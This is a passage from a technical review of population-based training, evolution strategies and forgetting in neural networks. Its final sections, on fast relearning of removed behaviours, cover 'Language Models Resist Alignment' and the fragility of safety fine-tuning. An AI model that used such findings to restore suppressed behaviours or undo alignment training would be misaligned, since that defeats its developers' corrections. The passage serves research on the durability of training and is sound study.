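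*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this luck matters by giving 32 simulated robots the same fixed settings and copying only weights. Copying improved results on two tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, compared with training all 32 separately. But repeated copying could also make results worse, because it left the population with too few different solutions to build on.

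Population-based training does not always copy a model's settings along with its weights. In the system by Xu and colleagues, a learner that copies another takes all of its weights but has an even chance of taking each setting or keeping its own. A learning rate that helped to produce good weights may therefore not spread with them, much as recombination separates a mutator from the mutations it produced. If some arrangement of the weights affects how a model learns later, that arrangement stays with the lineage until further training changes it.

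### Learning rates and mutation rates

The learning rate is the setting most like a mutation rate. Both influence how far a lineage changes, copies can inherit both, and lowering either can bring an immediate benefit. A model close to a good solution tends to overshoot if it takes large steps, and a well-adapted organism with a high mutation rate passes more harmful mutations to its offspring.

Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, measured how much this short-term benefit harms long-term adaptation in Avida's self-copying programs. They ran populations at 15 fixed mutation rates for about 15,000 generations. The populations that adapted best had about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. When the rate could evolve, it ended up orders of magnitude lower, even in populations that started above the best rate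 and passed it on the way down. In direct competition, programs that never mutated drove those with the best long-term rate extinct within 40 generations in all 50 trials.

In a simplified environment, selection found a nearly optimal mutation rate when each improvement was easy to reach. It failed when populations first had to cross a wide valley of low fitness, because lineages with low mutation rates could take over during the long wait for a beneficial mutation.

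Population-based training makes a similar mistake with learning rates. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) used it to train image classifiers in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*. Good hand-tuned schedules keep the learning rate high for much of training, even though lowering it raises accuracy immediately. Population-based training lowered it almost from the start. A network trained on the resulting schedule classified 71.7% of test images correctly, compared with 76.6% for one trained on a hand-tuned schedule.

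Population-based training can also face something like a fitness valley. Doulazmi and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid that could earn a fairly high reward by running on one leg. Learning a better gait required a period of falling over, and agents with low learning rates rarely got through it. In one run, the learning rate collapsed and the reward stopped improving after 340 million steps.

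If the task stays the same, a low learning rate is useful at the end of training, just as selection favours lower mutation rates in a well-adapted population. But poorly adapted populations could benefit from higher mutation rates, according to *Variable Mutation Rates as an Adaptive Strategy in Replicator Populations*. Similarly, a population of models that has settled on a low learning rate would adapt poorly if its objective suddenly changed.

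However, learning rates differ from mutation rates in two important ways. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, and raising the mutation rate does not make each one more likely to help, whereas raising the learning rate moves the model further in a direction that at least locally reduces its error. A bacterium can also produce many mutants, most of which die without affecting the others, but each training step changes the model itself.

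The timing of selection also differs. A mutator has no advantage until a useful mutation occurs, which may take many generations. A model can take thousands of training steps between comparisons, so its score already reflects much of the learning rate's effect when selection acts. Selection on the learning rate is therefore largely first-order for effects that appear before the next comparison, and second-order only for later effects.

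### Short-sighted selection

Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledged that their method is greedy: it takes the best immediate option without regard to later consequences. For example, suppose that model A scores 70 and gains 1 point per training interval, while model B scores 66 and gains 2. A greedy method favours A, although B would be ahead after five intervals if both kept improving at those rates.

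| Intervals completed | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 66 |
| 1 | 71 | 68 |
| 4 | 74 | 74 |
| 5 | 75 | 76 |
| 10 | 80 | 86 |

B is ahead only from the fifth interval on. If the algorithm replaces B with a copy of A before then, the population loses B's faster improvement, and the best score after ten intervals is 80 instead of 86.

The outcome can depend on small details of the rule. Suppose A is the best of eight learners, B is in the bottom two, and the standard deviation of the scores is 3. At the start, B is 4 points behind A, which is over the threshold of 3.5 in the rule used by Xu and colleagues, so B would be replaced. One interval later the gap is 3 points, so B would keep its weights and have its settings altered.

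Doulazmi and colleagues showed that the interval between comparisons controls how strongly population-based training favours short-term gains. They compared agents every million steps on five simulated movement tasks. After 50 million steps, population-based training did about as well as random search, in which the agents had random settings and never copied each other. After a billion steps, it scored lower than random search on four of the five tasks. On Walker2D, its score had risen only from 3,822 to 3,870, while random search had reached 7,005.

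Longer intervals between comparisons usually helped, but they let poor agents continue for longer, and the best interval varied between tasks. Doulazmi and colleagues therefore divided the population into four groups, which compared agents every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. An agent from a faster group could copy both the weights and the settings of a better agent from a slower group. An agent from a slower group could copy only the weights of a better agent from a faster group, so that it did not inherit a learning rate that had fallen too early. This version had the highest score on all five tasks after a billion steps, including 9,545 on Walker2D.

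### Selecting on the rate of improvement

Dalibard and Jaderberg tried to fix the same problem with FIRE PBT, a method that measures how fast models improve. It also divides the population into groups. It selects models in one group by their current score, as usual, and models in the other groups by how well their weights respond to further training.

To measure this response, a separate worker called an evaluator copies the weights of a model from one of these other groups. It trains them with the settings of the best model in the next group along the chain, which ends with the group that selects on score. The faster the evaluator improves, the higher the fitness of the model whose weights it copied. If it is clearly improving faster than the model whose settings it uses, that model copies the evaluator's weights. Weights can therefore pass from groups that have kept a high learning rate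 to groups with a lower one, which creates a gradual learning-rate schedule.

Models usually improve more slowly as their scores rise, so a fair comparison has to start from the same score. FIRE PBT looks for the point at which the weaker model reaches the stronger one's starting score. In the example, B reaches 70 after two intervals. In the two intervals after reaching 70, A rises to 72 and B to 74, so FIRE PBT rates B higher even though B's current score may still be lower.

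In the image experiment, FIRE PBT found schedules that gave 76.5% accuracy, almost the same as the hand-tuned schedule. FIRE PBT and ordinary population-based training each used 50 workers, but 18 of FIRE PBT's were evaluators. FIRE PBT also learned faster and reached higher final scores on two simulated movement tasks.

FIRE PBT includes a form of evolvability in the fitness score. Ordinary population-based training rewards fast learning only after it has produced a higher score, whereas FIRE PBT trains a copy of a model to measure how fast it improves, then uses that rate in selection. FIRE PBT measures improvement on the current objective, so quickly regaining an old behaviour gives a model no advantage unless that behaviour raises the current score.

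The method also assumes that if two networks perform similarly and train with similar settings, the one improving faster will finish higher. Doulazmi and colleagues call this a strong assumption and argue that it is best to measure long-term performance directly. Their concern is reasonable, because if B's gain fell to 1 point per interval after the third interval, B would stay one point behind A indefinitely, despite having looked like the better choice. The researchers did not compare the two methods experimentally, because FIRE PBT has no public implementation and repeating the image experiment would have taken too many resources.

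### Weights that change faster than settings

Borghi and colleagues developed a mathematical theory of population-based training for very large populations. It treats learning as a fast process that changes the weights, and selection and mutation as a slow process that changes the settings.

In their limiting case, each model trains for so long between rounds of selection that its weights forget where they started. They settle into a range of typical values that depends only on the settings, h. Selection then acts on what Borghi and colleagues call the effective fitness of those settings,

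F̄(h) = log(average of e^F)

where F is the fitness of a model and the average covers all the weights that training with settings h tends to produce. This formula favours settings with variable results. For example, if one set of settings always gives a fitness of 1 and another gives 0 or 2 with equal probability, both have an average fitness of 1. But their effective fitnesses are 1 and about 1.43, because selection makes more copies of the lucky models than it loses from the unlucky ones.

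If selection is weak and mutations are small, the share ρ of the population with settings h changes according to

∂ρ/∂t = ρ(F̄(h) − mean F̄) + (σ²/2)Δρ

The first term on the right increases the share of settings whose effective fitness is above the population's mean. The second represents mutations of typical size σ, which spread the population over nearby settings. With two possible settings and no mutation, the equation reduces to the one Günter Wagner derived for modifiers in 1981, with effective fitness in place of growth rate.

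Borghi and colleagues also proved that the population's average settings move towards the best settings if there is a single best choice and selection is strong enough. The best choice is the one with the highest effective fitness, so the result doesn't rule out short-sighted selection in ordinary training, where comparisons come long before the weights have settled.

In the limiting case, copying weights has no lasting effect on inherited behaviour. Any trace of an old behaviour in a lineage's weights would disappear before the next comparison, so only the settings could carry a long-term advantage.

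Language-model post-training seems to be far from this limit. Xu and colleagues found that, on a mixture of mathematics, science, programming and other tasks, learners that could alter their settings but never copied each other averaged 52.2% accuracy, compared with 60.6% for the full method. Learners that started from the original model with settings taken from the final population also did worse than the full method, so the inherited weights must have added something that good settings alone did not provide within the same training time. Borghi and colleagues tested their theory only on simple functions and on networks that learned to balance a pole, so their results provide no evidence that large models would reach the limit in practice.

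### Searches that pass on weights, prompts or code

Population-based training is one of a family of methods that copy, change and select AI systems. These methods differ in what a copy inherits, which determines whether selection could make the model itself relearn faster.

Some other methods also pass on weights. Model merging combines the weights of existing models into new ones, and another approach evolves language models' weights without gradient descent. PopuLoRA, which Xu and colleagues describe as the closest system to their own, trains one population of language models as teachers and another as students. Each population's target presumably shifts as the other changes, so this kind of system is more relevant to shifting objectives than eight learners with one fixed task.

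Other searches leave the weights alone and evolve the text or code around the model. Prompt evolution, for example, produces variants of a written instruction and keeps those that work best. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) applies the idea to coding agents, which consist of a language model and the code that instructs it and gives it tools. The search starts with one agent, which edits its own code to create a new one. After a test on coding problems, the new agent joins an archive from which the search picks later parents. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model, the score on a set of software problems rose from 20% to 50%, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that the model's weights stayed frozen throughout.

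Evolvability also matters in these searches. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, handwritten procedure generates the instructions for each change. In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents can rewrite the procedure that produces later changes, so selection can act on that procedure as a modifier.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's benchmark score does not reliably predict its potential for further improvement. They therefore proposed judging an agent by its descendants' benchmark results. This is deliberate lineage selection, and it could keep a model like B whose descendants do well even though its own first score was low.

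A search that changes only prompts or code leaves the model's weights fixed, so it cannot make the model relearn a removed behaviour in fewer training steps. It could still find a prompt that restores the behaviour immediately, and an archive could keep that prompt after the objective changed. Xu and colleagues also list newer methods that change prompts or code while continuing to train the model. In such a system, changes to the weights, to the prompts or code, or to both could make a behaviour easier to recover, so an experimenter would have to test the weights separately to identify the cause.

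## Do populations of neural networks evolve to learn faster?

Population-based training selects models for their current scores, but it could make their weights easier to train as a side effect. Frans and Witkowski argued in 2021 that evolution in a large population has this effect. Their clearest evidence comes from a simulation in which each individual consists of two numbers. In a much larger experiment with neural networks, published in 2026, some evolutionary methods coped well with changing tasks, but population-based training did not make networks more plastic.

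### A number that sets the size of mutations

Frans and Witkowski compare evolution to meta-learning, in which researchers judge a model by how well it performs after further training. The evolutionary equivalent is to judge an individual by the fitness of its descendants some generations later.

In their simplest test, each individual has two numbers, X and R, and its fitness is X. Its offspring have the values

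X′ = X + 1.05^R × z₁

R′ = R + z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are random draws from a normal distribution. R has no effect on an individual's own fitness, but raising it by 14 roughly doubles the size of the changes in X among the offspring.

Each generation had 1,000 offspring. When many lineages could survive at once, R rose steadily and X increased faster and faster. When only the fittest individual survived each generation, average fitness was higher at first but lower later, and R had no clear trend. R also had no trend when all individuals counted as equally fit.

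R rises only if the offspring of parents with different R compete with each other. Suppose A has X = 10 and R = 0, B has X = 9 and R = 14, and each has 500 offspring. A's best offspring will have an X of about 13 and B's about 15, so selection favours B's line and its high R spreads. But if A is the only survivor, it is the parent of all 1,000 offspring. Each offspring's jump in X depends on its parent's R, not its own, so choosing the offspring with the highest X does not favour a high R.

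This is a clear case of second-order selection, but the conditions were unusually favourable. X has no upper limit, and a large mutation is as likely to raise it as a small one, whereas large mutations in real organisms are mostly harmful. The population also doesn't have to cross a valley of low fitness, like the one that stopped selection from finding the best mutation rate in the Avida experiments of Clune, Misevic and colleagues. The objective in the two-number simulation also never changed.

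Frans and Witkowski changed the objective in another simulation, where individuals lived on a map and had positive fitness only inside evenly spaced squares. Every ten generations, the simulation shuffled the squares' values but kept their positions the same. Each individual inherited 16 numbers that determined how far away its offspring were likely to land. Populations evolved to place many offspring at the parent's own position and others 9 to 10 units away, which was the distance to the next square. When the values never changed, populations evolved to keep their offspring close instead. The shifting objective therefore favoured a useful way of exploring, though one suited to this map.

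The results were less clear for neural networks that controlled a simulated robot arm. The arm had to reach a goal that moved every 50 generations. Frans and Witkowski then gave each population 50 generations to adapt to a new goal. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Starting population | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved with moving goals, many survivors | −2.96 | −2.97 |
| Evolved with moving goals, one survivor | −10.84 | −34.59 |
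| Evolved with a fixed goal | −5.20 | −5.20 |
| Evolved without selection | −3.59 | −8.83 |
| New networks | −2.24 | −9.98 |

The population with many survivors had by far the best average, but the best new network beat every network in that population. Frans and Witkowski suggest that the population had stopped mutating a part of the network that still needed to improve. Selection had made the offspring more reliable, which helped the average but seems to have limited how far the population could adapt.

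### Eighteen settings with changing tasks

Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, compared evolutionary and gradient-based methods in 18 settings. The tasks included balancing a pole, driving an underpowered car up a hill and making a simulated body run, and the networks had between 371 and about 1.1 million weights. Each run had 20 tasks in a row, which alternated between two tasks in some settings and followed a longer sequence in others. A new task might shift the network's observations, alter the physics or reverse the controls, and the methods received no signal that anything had changed.

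They tested four kinds of method:

- A genetic algorithm keeps a set of networks, adds random noise to copies of them, and keeps the fittest of the old and new networks.
- Evolution strategies keep one network. In each generation they score many noisy copies of it, then move its weights towards those of the copies that did well.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard form of reinforcement learning that trains one network by gradient descent. Nisioti and colleagues also tested three variants designed to preserve plasticity.
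- Population-based PPO applies population-based training to several PPO learners.

Nisioti and colleagues measured how well a network performed at the end of training on each task and how much of that performance it later lost. They subtracted the loss from the performance to measure the balance between learning and forgetting. For example, a network that reaches 0.9 and later loses 0.5 has a balance of 0.4, while one that reaches 0.7 and later loses 0.1 has a balance of 0.6.

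The genetic algorithm learned best in ten of the 18 settings, but it forgot more than evolution strategies in every setting. Evolution strategies most consistently had the best balance. In eight settings, their balance was the highest of any method and significantly better than that of every gradient-based method. No gradient-based method achieved the equivalent in any setting. But when the controls alternated between normal and reversed on two of the tasks, evolution strategies learned only one of the arrangements, while the genetic algorithm relearned each one after every switch.

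These results show which methods handle change well, but they don't show that selection made the networks better learners. A genetic algorithm could do well on the twentieth task because it searches widely, even if its networks were no easier to improve than at the start. Testing this would require giving old and new populations the same unfamiliar task and algorithm, as Frans and Witkowski did with the robot arm.

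How easily a network adapts also depends on whether it is changed by mutation or by gradient descent. In several settings, the weights of networks evolved by the genetic algorithm grew by a factor of 10 to 100 or more. Weights this large make the gradients that PPO relies on almost disappear, but mutations still alter behaviour. A network that adapts easily through mutation could therefore be hard to retrain by gradient descent.

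### Wide and shared neighbourhoods

To explain why evolution strategies forgot less, Nisioti and colleagues added random noise to the weights of trained networks. They define a network's neighbourhood as the region of weights around it that still solve its task. The neighbourhood's width is the amount of noise, as a fraction of the size of each layer's weights, at which half of the noisy copies fail the task. If half fail at 3% noise, for example, the width is 0.03. A wide neighbourhood is the equivalent of mutational robustness.

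Evolution strategies had the widest neighbourhoods, with a median width 3.9 times that of PPO across 13 settings with small networks. This is probably because they improve the average score of noisy copies, which selects directly for robustness. The genetic algorithm's median width was 2.3 times that of PPO, and population-based PPO's was 2.0 times. The genetic algorithm's advantage was inconsistent, and its neighbourhoods were narrower than PPO's on the car task.

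A wide neighbourhood is most useful if it also contains solutions to the next task. The shared neighbourhood is the proportion of copies with 10% noise that solve both the current task and the next one. When the task alternated between a small and a large room, the shared neighbourhood was 94% for evolution strategies and 70% for the genetic algorithm. Across methods and settings, larger shared neighbourhoods tended to accompany a better balance between learning and forgetting (rank correlation 0.77).

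Part of this correlation is expected, because a network surrounded by solutions to both tasks probably solves both itself. A simulation with two weights supports the proposed mechanism more directly. Two tasks alternated, and their solutions overlapped in a small region. Evolution strategies settled in this region. The genetic algorithm also found it, but ended there in only one of 24 runs. Every network inside the region was equally fit, so the genetic algorithm's population drifted until the next task switch pulled it towards one task. With much smaller mutations, the population stayed inside the region in 21 of 24 runs.

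The networks did not become more robust as the tasks kept changing. Their neighbourhoods narrowed over the run under every method, though more slowly under evolution strategies than under PPO. In the digital organisms of Kumawat and colleagues, by contrast, repeated switching did build up easy mutations.

### Learning faster by keeping different networks

The genetic algorithm's plasticity seems to come partly from variation in its population. If the members differ enough, one of them may already be close to a solution when the task changes, and selection can quickly spread that member's traits.

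Nisioti and colleagues tested this by adding novelty search, which keeps a weak network if no fitter one behaves like it. In one test, the game DeepSea, the player descends a 12-by-12 grid and earns a reward only by making the right move at all 12 steps. Random play succeeds about once in 4,096 attempts. Each new task changed which moves were right. The genetic algorithm found the new solution after 11% of these changes without novelty search and after 57% with it.

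Novelty search also helped on the car task, but not on the pole-balancing task, where the genetic algorithm already recovered within about a generation. The benefit usually appeared only in the best member of the population. Averaging the weights of members with different solutions often produced a network that solved nothing.

A diverse population can therefore adapt quickly even if none of its members is an especially fast learner. A developer who keeps only the best network at the end loses most of this advantage. A population's quick adaptation is thus weak evidence that a single model taken from it would learn quickly.

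### Why population-based PPO seemed to do well

Nisioti and colleagues knew of no earlier study of population-based training under continual task changes. In most of their tests, eight learners took turns, so together they used as much experience as a single PPO learner. Weak learners copied strong ones after every ten updates per learner.

Population-based PPO had the best balance of all the gradient-based methods in eight settings. But each learner in the population also made only an eighth as many updates on each task as ordinary PPO. To separate the effect of the population from the effect of fewer updates, Nisioti and colleagues trained a single PPO learner with the same reduced number of updates. The table shows how well each method learned when the observations shifted between tasks, on a scale where 0 is an untrained network and 1 is the best result in that setting. In Acrobot, the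 task is to swing up a two-part pendulum.

| Method | Acrobot | Car on a hill | Pole balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One PPO learner, all updates | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| One PPO learner, an eighth of the updates | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Population-based PPO | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

A single learner got most of the improvement by making fewer updates, which delays the loss of plasticity that PPO suffers as it trains. Selection did help on the running task, where an eighth of the updates was too few for a single learner. With two alternating shifts in the observations, a single learner with reduced updates scored 0.77 and population-based PPO scored 0.98. Copying the best learner made up for the lack of training, but this selects for current performance rather than plasticity.

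The population's members also became nearly identical within a few tasks, so selection had few inherited differences to act on. In DeepSea, by contrast, the learners varied more in behaviour than those of any other population, but the best of them still earned less than half as much reward as the best network from novelty search.

In these experiments, population-based training copied only weights and kept the training settings fixed, so selection had no differences in learning rate to act on. Nisioti and colleagues mention a version that also altered the learning rate and the incentive to try varied actions. It retained more than evolution strategies did on the running task, but they left out its results because the other gradient-based methods could not tune their settings during a run. The experiment is therefore good evidence that copying weights among eight similar learners does not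 preserve plasticity, but it provides little evidence about the usual form of population-based training, in which settings evolve too.

### Selecting for adaptability outright

Some methods optimise directly for adaptability. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), introduced by Finn, Abbeel and Levine in 2017, searches for starting weights that give good results after a little training on any of several tasks. Evolvability ES, introduced by Gajewski and colleagues in 2019, searches for weights whose randomly altered copies behave in many different ways.

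The differences are clearest in what each method is designed to maximise. Here θ is a network's weights and F(θ) is its score. MAML uses a separate score Fᵢ for each task i and a learning rate α. For the other methods, ε is random noise, σ is its size, and B is a measure of behaviour, such as where a robot ends up.

| Method | What it tries to maximise |
|---|---|
| Population-based training | F(θ) |
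| Evolution strategies | The average of F(θ + σε) |
| MAML, with one training step | The average over tasks of Fᵢ(θ + α∇Fᵢ(θ)) |
| Evolvability ES | The spread of B(θ + σε) |

The expression θ + α∇Fᵢ(θ) gives the weights after one step of training on task i, so MAML scores a network on how it performs after that step. Suppose model A scores 80 on the current task and reaches 50 on a new one after a training step, while model B scores 70 and reaches 65. Population-based training favours A, while MAML favours B if the new task is typical of those it uses. Evolvability ES might favour neither, because it would score a robot higher if its noisy copies walked in all directions than if they all walked forwards, even if walking forwards earned the highest reward.

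MAML thus selects for adaptability directly, while population-based training does so only indirectly. MAML's success shows that some starting weights are much easier to train than others, but it doesn't show that selection for current performance would find them. FIRE PBT falls in between because it rewards fast improvement, but only on the current objective.

Direct selection also has drawbacks. Frans and Witkowski point out that MAML-like methods must train the model within every step of a larger search, which takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually keep the inner training short. The search may then favour changes that help in the short term but do harm later. Selecting for diversity, as in Evolvability ES, depends on which differences in behaviour the researchers choose to measure, and varied offspring are not necessarily fitter.

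### Do evolution strategies make language models forget?

Researchers have recently begun to fine-tune language models with evolution strategies, and they disagree about how much the models forget. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (*Evolution Strategies at Scale*, 2025) fine-tuned models with up to eight billion weights, using only 30 noisy copies at a time. They compared this method with GRPO, a common gradient-based method that generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that receive higher rewards.

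In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies and GRPO to train a model to give short answers. They then measured how far its output probabilities had moved from those of the original model, using KL divergence. When the two methods earned similar rewards, the divergence was 0.81 for evolution strategies and 1.59 for GRPO. The researchers took a low divergence as a sign that the model had kept its earlier abilities, but did not test a range of those abilities directly.

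Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, did test an earlier ability. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown, a number puzzle, and repeatedly checked its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. Under evolution strategies, the HellaSwag score fell by about 10% from its peak and kept falling after progress on Countdown had nearly stopped, while under GRPO it stayed stable. Evolution strategies also changed the weights about 1,000 times as much as GRPO did, and Abdi and colleagues argue that this caused the forgetting. But they tracked only one model and one earlier ability, and trained on only 200 puzzles.

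Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, offer an explanation for the large changes. Most directions in which the weights can move have little effect on the reward, so evolution strategies drift along them at random. The expected squared distance from this drift is

α²dT/N

where α is the learning rate, d the number of weights, T the number of iterations and N the number of noisy copies. In their experiment, α was 0.00075, d about four billion, T 100 for each task and N 30. The formula gives a squared distance of about 7,500, or a distance of 87, and they measured 87.3. After four tasks the distance was 173, almost exactly twice as far, as expected from a random walk with four times as many steps. GRPO had moved the weights by only 1.84.

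This drift did not harm every ability. After the four tasks, the model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% under evolution strategies and risen to 78.3% under GRPO. Its score on an instruction-following test had risen from 79.7% to 81.9% under evolution strategies and fallen to 78.4% under GRPO. With 300 iterations per task instead of 100, evolution strategies clearly damaged performance on the earlier tasks.

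Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that evolution strategies moved the weights of four models 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but largely preserved their other abilities. The researchers could also undo most of the smaller weight changes with little effect on the trained task. They suggest that the model used by Abdi and colleagues had overfitted its small training set. On tasks outside the training set, evolution strategies did better than GRPO when three of the models had 32 attempts at each question, but GRPO had the higher average for all three when they had a single attempt.

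Together, these results suggest that evolution strategies do not always cause serious forgetting, but the risk grows if training continues after the model has stopped improving. Evolution strategies can also cause severe forgetting in other kinds of network. *Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks* (Pitzalis, Nisioti and colleagues, 2026) found this when simulated robots learned a series of movement tasks, though replaying earlier tasks reduced the forgetting.

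Some of the lost performance may also be recoverable. *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues, 2026), a reply from a group that includes Qiu, reports that performance on earlier tasks often recovered as training with evolution strategies continued. The paper therefore describes the losses as drift rather than irreversible forgetting, and reports that reinforcement learning can cause them too. If an ability can return this way, a low score partway through training does not show that the model has lost what it needs to perform the task.

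## Why do models regain removed behaviours quickly even without selection?

A single network trained outside a population can regain a removed behaviour quickly, because fine-tuning usually stops a behaviour long before it damages the mechanisms that produce it. Any effect of selection would be in addition to this.

Neural networks have long been known to show savings, meaning that they relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) lists studies going back to 1987 in which training a network on unrelated associations could even restore forgotten ones. Recent experiments have measured how long the machinery behind this fast relearning survives and what eventually erodes it.

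### Output changes before representations do

Luo and colleagues could follow forgetting closely because they knew every rule of the grammar that their models learned. The grammar starts with one symbol, which expands into a pair of symbols. Each of these expands into another pair, and so on for four levels, which produces a sequence of 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions, and the fine-tuning data used only three of them, without penalising the others.

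The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules, starting at the bottom level. If m is the number of expansions left for each symbol, the time this took at level ℓ was roughly proportional to

m^(ℓ/2)

With three expansions left, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below it. The proposed reason is that deleting a rule near the top changes the probability of any single token less, which gives gradient descent a weaker signal. The derivation strictly holds only at the bottom level, and Luo and colleagues consider the match at higher levels an open problem.

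To test whether the models had also lost the rules internally, the researchers replaced one expansion in a sequence with a deleted synonym and compared the model's activations for the two versions. The activations stayed nearly identical until training had run for orders of magnitude more steps than it took to change the output.

Before retraining, the models still used deleted rules in the input to predict what came next, but they almost always continued the text with the remaining rules. Prompting them with the deleted rules would therefore not have revealed how much retraining could recover.

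### Steady updates and random drift

The two kinds of forgetting depend on the learning rate in different ways. Luo and colleagues used Adam, a common training algorithm that makes each update to a weight roughly as large as the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. If all the updates go in the same direction, the weight moves about ηt in t steps. If their directions vary at random, they mostly cancel out, and the weight moves only about η√t. Moving a distance D therefore takes about D/η steps for updates in the same direction and (D/η)² steps for random ones.

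For example, suppose that a weight has to move by 0.1. At the three learning rates that the researchers tried, this would take:

| Learning rate | Steps with steady updates | Steps with random updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 3,333 | 11.1 million |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.0003 | 333 | 111,000 |

In the experiments, the time until the models stopped producing the deleted rules was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time until their representations changed was proportional to 1/η². This is what we would expect if the fine-tuning data steadily push the output towards the remaining rules, while random differences between batches cause a random walk that gradually erodes the representations. Hoy, Wang and Pan found a similar random walk in models fine-tuned with evolution strategies.

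Another test points to random drift. Luo and colleagues changed the training so that it ignored wrong tokens once they had become very unlikely. The output of deleted rules then stopped falling and stayed low, but the representations eroded on the same schedule as before, so continued pressure against the deleted rules did not cause the erosion.

Tripling the learning rate makes a behaviour stop in a third of the time, but makes its representations fade in a ninth of the time. Two models fine-tuned at different learning rates could therefore differ in relearning time even without selection for fast relearning. Weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero, can also make the representations fade sooner, while pulling the weights towards their pretrained values can preserve the representations. Neither changed how quickly the behaviour stopped.

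### Relearning compared with learning from scratch

At every level of the grammar, relearning time grew with the length of the fine-tuning. It began to grow while the representations were still intact, so their loss cannot be the only cause. Longer fine-tuning also made the deleted rules less probable, and retraining had to reverse this. Relearning time seems to depend both on how strongly fine-tuning has suppressed a behaviour and on how intact its representations are.

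The comparison with a network that started from random weights depended on the level and on when retraining began:

| Level of the grammar | Retraining after the output had changed | Retraining after the representations had faded |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (top) | Faster than from scratch | Faster than from scratch |
| 3 | Faster | Slower |
| 2 | Faster | Slower |
| 1 (bottom) | Slower | Slower |

At the bottom level, the fine-tuned network relearned the rules more slowly than a new network learned them, because a new network needs very few steps and the fine-tuned one first has to undo the suppression. A new network takes much longer to build the representations for the higher levels, so already having them gives the fine-tuned network a greater advantage there. These relearning results come from a single training run, so the exact times may not be reliable.

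Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model with 34 million weights, which they trained on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped producing French well before step 100. When bilingual training resumed at step 100, its French recovered almost immediately. When it resumed at step 1,000 or later, recovery took nearly as long as learning French took a model that had only seen English. However, in larger models that learned to avoid certain code-formatting styles, the researchers found a similar gap between the two kinds of forgetting only in some cases.

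Image classifiers can also retain useful information about a task they seem to have forgotten. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), a network's accuracy on its first task fell from 54.8% to zero as it learned later ones. The researchers then replaced the final layer and trained only the new one on the first task, which brought accuracy back to 41.5%. Not all of this recovery necessarily came from retained information. The later tasks probably contributed, because the early layers had become more useful for the first task than they were when the network originally learned it.

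### The elasticity hypothesis

Another explanation for fast relearning is that pretraining uses far more data than fine-tuning. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

They treat a language model as a way of compressing text. If a model gives the correct next token probability p, an ideal code can store that token in −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict text is therefore equivalent to training it to compress text.

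Suppose that a model compresses a very large pretraining dataset D₁ and a much smaller alignment dataset D₂, and that somebody then adds a little new data, D₃. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses the first two datasets. Ji and colleagues derived

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl)

where l is the size of D₃ relative to D₂, k is the size of D₁ relative to D₂, and Θ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the new data damage what the model learned from alignment roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. When somebody pulls on them, the stiffer one stretches less, and a larger dataset acts like a stiffer spring.

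The theorem relies on strong simplifications. It assumes that the data follow a particular kind of distribution, which the researchers name as its main theoretical limitation. It also treats the model as fitting all three datasets together, so the order of training makes no difference, although in practice alignment comes after pretraining. Experiments are needed to show whether real models behave this way.

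In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved models at three points during fine-tuning and collected answers from each version. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. This fits the hypothesis, but the later version had already been in the earlier state, so ordinary savings (faster relearning of something learned before) could have the same effect.

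In another experiment, the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews, using 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and then trained them on a smaller number of negative reviews. Models with more positive training started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

This seems to conflict with the grammar experiments, in which longer fine-tuning made the old behaviour slower to return. Luo and colleagues counted the steps to a fixed threshold, while Ji and colleagues compared how steeply scores fell. A higher score has further to fall, but that does not explain why the models with the most positive training ended up with the lowest scores. The effect of fine-tuning length on relearning may therefore depend on the task and data.

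Later work partly supports the hypothesis. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on different selections of harmless instructions. A Qwen model stayed closer to its pretrained version when trained on examples with large gradients than on examples with medium gradients (KL divergence of 0.14 compared with 0.18). For a Llama model, the figures were 0.51 and 0.68. However, larger gradients correlated only modestly with movement towards the pretrained weights in parts of the last layer (0.18 to 0.41), and showed no clear association with it in the middle layers.

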